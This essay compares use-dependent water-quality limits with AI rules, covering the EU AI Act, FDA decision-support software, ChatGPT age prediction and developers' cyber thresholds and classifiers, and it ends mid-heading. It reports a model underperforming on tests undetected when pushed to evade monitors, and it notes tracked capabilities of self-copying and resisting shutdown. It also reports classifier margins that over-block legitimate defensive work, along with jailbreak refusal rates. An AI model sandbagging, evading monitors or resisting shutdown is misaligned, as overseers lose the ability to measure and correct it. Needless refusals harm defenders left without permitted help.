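Engineers track dissolved salts by measuring how strongly the water resists an electric current. AAMI's standard requires at least 1 megohm-centimetre from the deionisers that some dialysis clinics use. Chip factories aim for about 18 in their rinse water, close to the value for water with nothing dissolved in it. But a hospital could not rely on the factory's tests to inject this water into patients, because a chip maker has no reason to test for endotoxins.

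### Water for crops

Farmers in dry regions irrigate with treated sewage, which may still contain microbes from human waste. EU Regulation 2020/741, which has applied since June 2023, sorts this water into four classes. Each class has a limit on the amount of *E. coli* per 100 millilitres, because this gut bacterium indicates faecal contamination.

| Class | *E. coli* limit | Crops | Irrigation method |
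| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | Food eaten raw whose edible part touches the water, including root crops | Any |
| B | 100 | Food eaten raw that grows above ground and does not touch the water; food for processing; non-food crops, including animal feed | Any |
| C | 1,000 | The same as class B | Drip irrigation, or another method that keeps water off the edible part |
| D | 10,000 | Industrial, energy and seed crops | Any |

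The class of water a crop needs depends on how microbes in the water could reach someone's mouth. Lettuce needs class A because people eat the wet leaves raw. Wheat for flour can have class B because processing can kill more of the microbes. Nobody eats willow grown for fuel, so its water can contain up to a thousand times as many *E. coli* as the water used on lettuce. Even class A water is not drinking water, for which the WHO guideline is no detectable *E. coli* in 100 millilitres.

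Classes B and C cover the same crops, but class C water must be applied by drip irrigation, which releases it slowly onto or under the soil, so a tomato on its stem stays dry. The regulation allows class C water to contain ten times as much bacteria because drip irrigation limits contact with the crop. This reduces the treatment needed but makes safety depend on the farmer. A farmer who sprays class C water from a sprinkler removes that protection, and tests at the treatment plant would not detect it.

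Class A also requires filtration and limits cloudiness and organic matter. Where irrigation might create a fine spray, the regulation adds a limit on *Legionella*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia when people inhale it. The people at risk are then farm workers and passers-by, whatever happens to the crop afterwards.

California has a similar system in Title 22 of its Code of Regulations. Its limits are for total coliforms, a broader group of bacteria than *E. coli*, so they are not directly comparable with the European ones. Suppliers must filter and disinfect recycled water that touches the edible part of a food crop, and the median count must not exceed 2.2 coliforms per 100 millilitres. If the edible part grows above ground and the water doesn't touch it, the same limit applies but filtration is not required. The limit rises to a median of 23 for dairy pasture, cemeteries and restricted-access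 golf courses.

California and the EU considered much the same routes of infection but set different limits. California's lowest category is undisinfected water, which growers can use in orchards and vineyards if it does not touch the fruit, whereas the EU requires disinfection in every class. California is stricter about milk. It requires disinfected water for dairy pasture but not for beef cattle pasture, while the EU puts feed for both kinds of animal in classes B and C.

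### A nitrate limit that depends on the user

These limits depend on how the water is used, but US law also has a drinking-water limit that depends on who might drink it. Nitrate gets into wells from fertiliser, septic tanks and sewage, and its maximum contaminant level (MCL) is 10 mg/L, measured as nitrogen. According to EPA, infants under six months who drink water above that level could become seriously ill and, without treatment, die. They become short of breath and develop blue-baby syndrome, in which the blood cannot carry enough oxygen.

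Older children and adults are much less sensitive. The exception in eCFR's *Maximum contaminant levels for inorganic chemicals*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, therefore lets a state allow up to 20 mg/L in some places. It applies only to non-community systems, which are public supplies that do not mainly serve year-round residents. A factory or campsite with its own well might have one. The rule, 40 CFR 141.11(d), requires the supplier to satisfy the state on four points:

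- The water will not be available to children under six months old.
- The supplier will keep a notice on continuous display, stating that nitrate exceeds 10 mg/L and what the possible health effects are.
- Local and state public health authorities will be told every year about nitrate levels above 10 mg/L.
- No adverse health effects will result.

The last condition is strange, because a supplier cannot prove in advance that nobody will fall ill. It is probably a safeguard for the state, which has discretion over the whole arrangement and could cite this condition as a reason to refuse.

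The difference between the 10 and 20 mg/L limits depends entirely on keeping babies away, not on how the water is used, since an adult and a baby may both drink from the same tap. Nobody checks ages at the tap, so the supplier relies on the type of place to keep babies away. That is more convincing for a quarry than for a campsite, where a parent might mix infant formula without reading the notice.

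The nitrate exception is probably the closest that water law comes to an AI access tier. However, it lets everyone use the supply except a group that the water could hurt, while Anthropic's restricted tiers limit a capability to people the company has approved.

### Why the grades do not form a single ladder

One of these grades can be stricter than another on some properties and looser on others. Dialysis water, for example, has a stricter limit than US drinking water on fluoride but a looser one on selenium. The grades therefore cannot be ranked from irrigation water to drinking water to medical water, since each grade would have to be at least as strict as the one below it on every property.

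Water quality limits for different uses form what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. Water for Injection ranks above Purified Water because it has the same limits plus one for endotoxins. Boiler water and drinking water cannot be ranked because each can contain substances that make it unfit for the other's use.

A regulator could not make one grade of water that suits everybody by taking the strictest limit for every property. Cost is one obstacle, but the more basic problem is that some uses have conflicting requirements. US rules require suppliers that draw on rivers and lakes to keep at least 0.2 mg/L of disinfectant in the water entering their pipes, so that microbes do not grow on the way to the tap. ISO allows dialysis water no more than 0.1 mg/L of total chlorine. Water disinfected with chlorine or chloramine cannot meet both requirements,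 so the clinic has to remove the disinfectant on site. This leaves the water unprotected against bacteria, which the clinic then has to control in some other way.

Crops also need different limits from people. Nitrate is dangerous to babies but fertilises maize, and boron at a concentration that people can safely drink can damage lemon trees. Purity can also be a drawback. In Curaçao, water with more dissolved minerals would have corroded the cement less.

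Limits form a single scale from strict to loose when only one property matters. The limits for Europe's four irrigation classes rise from 10 to 10,000 *E. coli* because all four deal mainly with the same danger, microbes from sewage. AI access tiers would also form a single scale if there were only one kind of misuse to worry about, but Anthropic has separate safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

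## AI rules that depend on the use and on who could be harmed

Water quality limits vary by use because each use exposes different people, or exposes people by a different route. Some AI rules vary for similar reasons. The European Union's AI Act sets far more requirements for software that ranks job applicants than for software that drafts adverts, even if both run on the same model. In the United States, medical software that advises doctors can be exempt from rules that apply to similar software for patients. OpenAI's ChatGPT has extra protections for users under 18.

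### The EU AI Act's tiers

The AI Act became law in 2024. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems in their work. An employer or a hospital is typically a deployer. Their duties depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

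The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Whether a use is legal can depend on the setting. Software that infers people's emotions is generally illegal in workplaces and schools, but elsewhere it is usually high-risk, the next level down.

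High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For limited-risk systems, the Act requires transparency, so the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act sets no specific duties for the rest, such as spam filters. The levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be subject to both high-risk and transparency duties.

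The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the Act's newest prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. Providers may still develop image generation and editing. A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system meant for such material, or one that predictably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. Using a system to make intimate images of an adult is legal if that person consents.

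The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk rules. The table lists the dates that now apply, which come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
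| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery |

Without the delay, the hiring rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, National Law Review reported. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties of risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real".

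### One model, two uses

Suppose a shoe company pays for a general-purpose AI model. Its marketing department uses the model to draft adverts, and its personnel department wants to use it to rank 500 applicants for a job.

The Act requires little for the adverts. The provider has to mark generated content so that software can detect it. The shoe company has to disclose the use of AI if an advert contains a deepfake, such as a realistic video of a footballer in shoes they never wore. It does not have to disclose that AI wrote an ordinary slogan.

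Ranking job applicants is high-risk because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Most of the duties fall on the system's provider. Before supplying the system, the provider has to assess the risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping and design the system so that a person can overrule it. The provider must then keep managing the risks for as long as the system is in use.

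As the deployer, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's records and tell applicants that it is using the system. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the system played in the decision.

Small differences in the task can change which duties apply. Using AI to choose who sees a job advert is high-risk, because the Act's list of hiring uses includes targeted job adverts, but using it to draft the advert is not. The Act exempts some narrow preparatory tasks, such as putting CVs into a standard format. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it almost certainly would not apply to a tool that ranks applicants.

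Until December 2027, applicants have to rely on older laws about discrimination and data protection.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

The provider in this example sold a general writing assistant, and the shoe company turned it into a hiring tool. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The shoe company would therefore have to assess the system's risks and write its technical documentation, in addition to overseeing the rankings.

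The original company no longer counts as the provider of that system. It still has to give the shoe company the information and technical help needed to comply, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that sell general-purpose AI therefore have a good reason to write terms that exclude use in hiring.

Dialysis clinics are in a similar position, since they must bring a water company's drinking water up to dialysis quality themselves. In 1986, European governments asked water companies to warn health authorities about aluminium, which is much like the help the AI Act requires from an original provider. But a clinic can test its water and buy a reverse osmosis unit, while a shoe company has no comparable way to find and remove bias in another company's model and probably cannot see the model's training data.

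### General-purpose models and computing power

The risk levels suit systems with a stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. The Act therefore regulates these models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research explains. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documentation. They have several more if their models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

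Regulators cannot easily measure such capabilities directly, so the Act uses computing power as an indicator. It presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that total is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

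A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may still sell it, but must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if every customer only uses the model to write adverts. A rule based on intended purpose would do little to stop someone who wanted to build a weapon, because no provider would list weapon-building as a purpose.

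Computing power is a rough guide to capability, because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the group and the Commission add models that fall below the threshold. The nearest equivalent in water regulation is probably a safety rule for large dams, which applies whether the water is for drinking or irrigation.

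### Medical software for doctors and for patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress removed some software that supports medical decisions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains which software qualifies. The law sets four conditions:

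- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

FDA does not regulate software that meets all four as a device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

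A program for doctors may well be exempt if it reads a patient's test results and allergies, recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline it followed. A version that gives the same advice directly to patients fails the third condition. FDA's policies on device software still cover that version, but they don't require the agency to review every low-risk product before sale.

A wrong recommendation could harm the patient whether the software is for doctors or for patients, but a doctor has a chance to catch the error first. The doctor's judgement protects the patient somewhat as the gut protects someone who drinks water containing aluminium. Software for patients removes that protection because it bypasses the doctor, as dialysis bypasses the gut.

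Doctors are a less dependable barrier than the gut because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them, a tendency called automation bias. A doctor in a hurry has little time to check. According to National Law Review, FDA considers how urgent a decision is and how much the software automates when it judges whether a professional can review the software's reasoning. Software for emergencies is therefore more likely to count as a medical device, even if only doctors use it.

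The 2026 guidance also loosened the rules. FDA will not enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A doctor can accept a single recommendation without having to choose from a list of options, so patients now depend more on doctors checking the software's reasoning.

### Age settings in ChatGPT

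On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a group of settings, instructions and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. Users get them automatically if they give an age in that range or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

The settings reduce graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes extreme dieting. These users see no adverts. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

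A water supplier that uses the nitrate exception can rely on the type of site to keep babies away, but OpenAI has to estimate each user's age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. It can also use the general topics they discuss. When the user's age is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teenage settings.

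Adults who get the teenage settings by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

The only published error rate seems to come from a *Wall Street Journal* report in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

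TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported the opposite mistake, in which some adults received the teenage settings, but did not say how often it happened. OpenAI could catch more minors by applying those settings on weaker evidence that a user is a minor, but this would also misclassify more adults. There is a good case for doing so, because a missed teenager loses the protections, while a misclassified adult mostly loses some time and privacy in proving their age.

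An outside test suggests that the system too readily treated users as adults. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and needing lifts from their parents. None of the accounts switched to the teenage settings, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies.

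The test used too few accounts to give an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that tracks habits over time. The institute also gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). But a user saying they are 13 is about as clear a signal as the system could get.

### How well the water model fits

Water quality limits are a better model for these rules than for the access tiers for security professionals, because these rules protect the person who could be harmed, such as the applicant, the patient or the teenager. Water limits give extra protection to bottle-fed infants, and these rules do the same for a patient with no medical training or a 14-year-old, neither of whom has to prove that they can be trusted.

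A job applicant has no more control over an employer's software than a dialysis patient has over a clinic's filters, so it makes sense to put the duties on the companies that supply and use the software. A dialysis patient has no reason to get around the fluoride limit, but teenagers often choose the chatbot themselves, and some would rather have the adult version.

The analogy with water limits is weaker for what the rules require. A fluoride limit is a number, and a laboratory can check whether water meets it. The AI Act's high-risk duties are mostly processes, such as managing risks, keeping documents and arranging human oversight. Even for accuracy, the Act requires an "appropriate" level, and the provider declares its own figures. A company could carry out all these processes and still produce a ranking tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

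Technical standards may eventually make the duties more precise. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Those bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for the Act, which covers another process, the provider's quality management.

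Water regulators also prescribe processes when they cannot measure a contaminant well enough. WHO's log reductions for microbes are an example, but assessors derive them from a dose-response model. No accepted model relates the amount of human oversight to the number of applicants a company wrongly rejects. It is also unclear what would count as the dose, since one unfair ranking can keep a person from getting a job.

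Regulators can still measure results. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats hiring one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of discrimination. If an employer hires 5 percent of the men who apply and 3 percent of the women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The ratio describes only that employer's applicants, so the same software could give a different ratio at another company, whereas fluoride would be equally toxic at both.

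The Youth AI Safety Institute also tested ChatGPT with 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis hotline, a health professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT supplied at least one of these in 77 percent of its replies before the teenage settings launched and 74 percent afterwards. The institute sets a pass mark of 95 percent for the five gravest kinds of harm, and ChatGPT missed it on three. The pass mark works much like a contaminant limit, but the institute had no dose-response curve showing how many teenagers would be harmed at 95 percent or at 90.

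## Where developers draw the line for a dangerous AI capability

When misuse of an AI model could harm large numbers of people, its developer has to decide how capable the model can become before it needs extra safeguards, and which requests those safeguards should block. Developers describe both limits mainly in words, so applying them takes much more judgement than checking water against a limit in milligrams per litre.

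### From a harm to a threshold

A developer usually starts from a disaster it wants to prevent and works back to the ability that would make it more likely. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes this process for cyberattacks. Staff first pick the most severe outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, often by studying past attacks like NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then set out what tools, skills and resources an attacker would need, and which attackers to consider, from novices to the most advanced hacking groups.

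Suppose a developer wants to prevent an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. If the hardest part is finding an unknown flaw in software that the hospitals share, and only a few hundred people can do that, the shortage of experts protects the hospitals. A model that could find such flaws for anyone would remove that protection, so the developer would set a threshold at that ability, test new models for it and add safeguards once a model had it.

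OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can trace a plausible path from the capability to such harm and measure the capability with tests. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause in the same way with older tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

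The requirement for a test resembles EPA's position that laboratories must be able to measure a contaminant at its drinking-water limit. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for capabilities it cannot yet assess rigorously, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic word their thresholds

OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

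OpenAI classes a model as Critical if, with no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then stop developing the model until the company has specified which safeguards would be good enough for that level.

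This rule uses words like "many" and "hardened" instead of a number like fluoride's 4.0 mg/L, so two experts could test the same model and disagree about whether those words apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its author worried that AI could make human hackers far more dangerous well before it automated their work, and that a threshold about automation might miss this. But the author thought misuse was a fairly low-stakes problem for models that a company runs on its own computers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model.

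The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to use them. The background matters because a model could help a science graduate a great deal and a specialist hardly at all. A higher threshold covers well-funded teams that want to develop a new weapon and would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers those in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to meet a California law.

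Anthropic also sets a cybersecurity limit in its rules for Fable 5's classifiers, which aim to stop the model from finding software flaws that are "not easily found by other widely available models". This limit depends on what other models can do, unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, which describes what a model can do to a target.

Anthropic's policy does not fix the deciding tests in advance, because the company thinks AI is developing too quickly for that. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. The company does not promise to follow all of its recommendations for the industry if competitors ignore them.

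### The first model to cross OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026, to a then-unreleased model called Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Without waiting for a firm result, it tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Toxicologists are similarly cautious about gaps in the evidence, and add an uncertainty factor when a study is missing.

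OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

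On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, expanded monitoring and limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected users.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards for a Critical model without specifying them, so OpenAI set much of that standard in the same weeks it was preparing Astra for release. By contrast, the EPA published its limits for PFOA and PFOS five years before suppliers had to meet them, which gave others time to examine and challenge the limits. OpenAI now plans to revise its framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

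### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer still has to choose which requests to block. Anthropic published its choices for Fable 5 in early July 2026, when it restored access to the model after a suspension (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The model's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

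| Category | Example | What the classifiers aim to do | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block all | It helps attackers far more than defenders |
| High-risk dual use | Simulating an attack to test a company's defences | Block for now | It is routine security work, but a crime without permission |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public internet | Allow many, but block a large fraction | Defenders use it more than attackers do |
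| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow | It has almost no potential for abuse |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, security teams regularly practise hiding from antivirus software to test their own defences. Anthropic prohibits this anyway because it is common in real attacks and could do a lot of harm.

A request is high-risk when a hired tester and a criminal would do the same things, and only the system owner's permission separates them. A classifier cannot detect that permission, so Anthropic expects to block these requests until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. A request can also be high-risk because of its target, as with security tests of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems.

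Searching for flaws in software can be high-risk or low-risk. Anthropic wants to allow most of it, except searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts find, because security experts have long held that defenders gain more from learning about flaws than attackers do. This boundary must be hard to apply, since a classifier cannot easily tell how hard a flaw is to find before the model has found it.

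Benign requests can look much like prohibited ones. A request to explain how a piece of malware works is benign and a request to improve it is prohibited, but both may contain the same code. The EU sorts irrigation water into four classes, and a laboratory can usually assign water to one of them by counting bacteria, whereas a classifier that screens AI requests has to infer the user's purpose from a few lines of text.

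### What the safety margin costs

Because the classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic has them also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A classifier typically scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a cutoff, so lowering the cutoff widens the margin.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. At one cutoff, a classifier might block 90 of the harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. At a lower cutoff, it might block 99 harmful requests and 8,000 harmless ones. The lower cutoff would stop nine more harmful requests but also block 7,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those nine requests could do.

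Anthropic made the safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category, which Anthropic does not consider highly concerning. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that less than 5 percent of sessions fell back to a weaker model. That figure includes requests about biology, chemistry and distillation, and it counts harmless and dangerous requests together, so it is not an error rate.

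OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could similarly slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The margin can also vary between users of the same model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

The safety margin and the uncertainty factor both accept a known drawback to guard against an unknown danger. By convention, toxicologists usually start with a factor of 100 for an animal study, explain any departure from it, and publish the result, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Anthropic, by contrast, can widen or narrow its margin at any time. It illustrates the margin with a diagram but gives no figure for its width, so a user whose request fails today cannot tell whether the same request would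 have passed last week.

This flexibility lets Anthropic narrow the margin as soon as its classifiers improve, whereas WHO updates some of its values only when it next reviews the chemical. But a company under commercial pressure could narrow the margin too far, and outsiders might not notice.

Too large an uncertainty factor makes water more expensive to treat but no more toxic. In contrast, an overly wide safety margin on an AI model can make software less secure, because it blocks help to some people who are trying to fix flaws before an attacker finds them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers must weigh a capability's benefits to defenders when they choose safeguards.

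An early version of Anthropic's policy called for something closer to an uncertainty factor: a sixfold buffer, meant to leave room for a model to grow before it became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

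### Measuring uplift against other tools

Uplift depends on what other tools a user could turn to, so a model's uplift can fall even if the model stays the same.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs use. It became public in December 2021. If someone had got past a model's safeguards then and the model had found the flaw when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate the failure as severe. If the same thing happened today, Anthropic would put the uplift at zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

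The same reasoning applies to Fable 5's classifiers. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests therefore moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Other thresholds use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from shifting, but it becomes less realistic each year because attackers use current tools.

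If developers judge a model only by how much risk it adds to that from other companies' models, the whole industry could gradually become less careful. Once one company released a dangerous capability without safeguards, every other company could argue that its own model added little. Each might be right about its own model while the total risk kept growing. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

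WHO also considers other sources when it decides how much of a chemical's tolerable daily intake may come from water. If people start to get more of the chemical from food, less of the tolerable intake is left for water, so the water limit should become stricter. Anthropic's limit instead becomes looser when people can get more help with hacking from other tools.

Doses of a contaminant add up in the body, and the second milligram does as much harm as the first, whereas someone who already knows about a security flaw gains almost nothing from hearing about it again. But some kinds of help do add up. One tool might find a flaw and another might write the attack, and together they could be more dangerous than either alone. Testing each model's uplift separately could miss this, and AI has no equivalent of a tolerable daily intake to cap the total.

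### Whether the threshold could be a number

A numerical limit would need a score that measures capability reliably. Cybersecurity scores change quickly. On one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a developer had set a limit of 50 percent in August, a new model would have passed it within three months. Once models reach 100 percent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, a test can no longer show which of them is more capable.

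The result also depends heavily on the choice of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, or 38 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15 percent. Astra proved highly capable on both tests, but a limit of 50 percent would have allowed it under Irregular's test and banned it under the other.

Even on a single test, the score depends on the tools and computing power that testers give the model. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in *n* attempts is:

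chance = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

That gives a 10 percent chance of success with one attempt, 65 percent with ten and more than 99 percent with fifty. An attacker with enough money can pay for fifty attempts, so a tester who allows only one will underestimate the danger. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

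A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. If OpenAI suspects this, its framework allows it to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The benchmark dose method is similarly cautious, using the lower end of a range of possible doses. OpenAI's caution may be necessary. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

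Even a reliable score would not be enough to set a limit, because there is no accepted way to convert a score into expected harm. Toxicologists can estimate how many extra cancers a given concentration of a contaminant would cause, but nobody can calculate how many more attacks would follow if a model solved 86 of Irregular's challenges instead of 34. That depends on how many people want to attack, what they already know and how quickly defenders repair their systems, perhaps with the same model.

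Some AI rules use numerical thresholds, but mostly for quantities that are easier to measure than capabilities. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would cover large companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, because dangerous models may come to need less computing power.

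Anthropic's draft scale for failures of its safeguards also produces a number, from 0 to 4. Assessors score how much uplift the failure gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it affects, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily attackers could learn of it. They add up the scores to get a level, which they can raise if they think it understates the danger. The levels rank failures by expert judgement and do not measure harm, so level 4 does not correspond to any particular number of victims.

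Developers can measure the safeguards themselves more easily. In OpenAI's test of cybersecurity requests designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra's refusals let 8.5 percent through, which water engineers would call a reduction of about one log. The result does not show what share of real attacks would succeed, because OpenAI chose these requests for their difficulty and Astra's other safeguards should stop some of those that got through. WHO can calculate how many logs of reduction a treatment plant needs because it starts from a tolerable burden of disease. OpenAI has no similar calculation for cyberattacks, so it has to judge for itself whether its safeguards are strong enough.

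## AI access tiers for verified users

A classifier usually cannot distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to check who sends a request. They relax some cybersecurity safeguards for people and organisations that pass. In April 2026 they disagreed about how many people to admit. By December their rules were much more similar, though on one point their positions had reversed.

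### One model under two names

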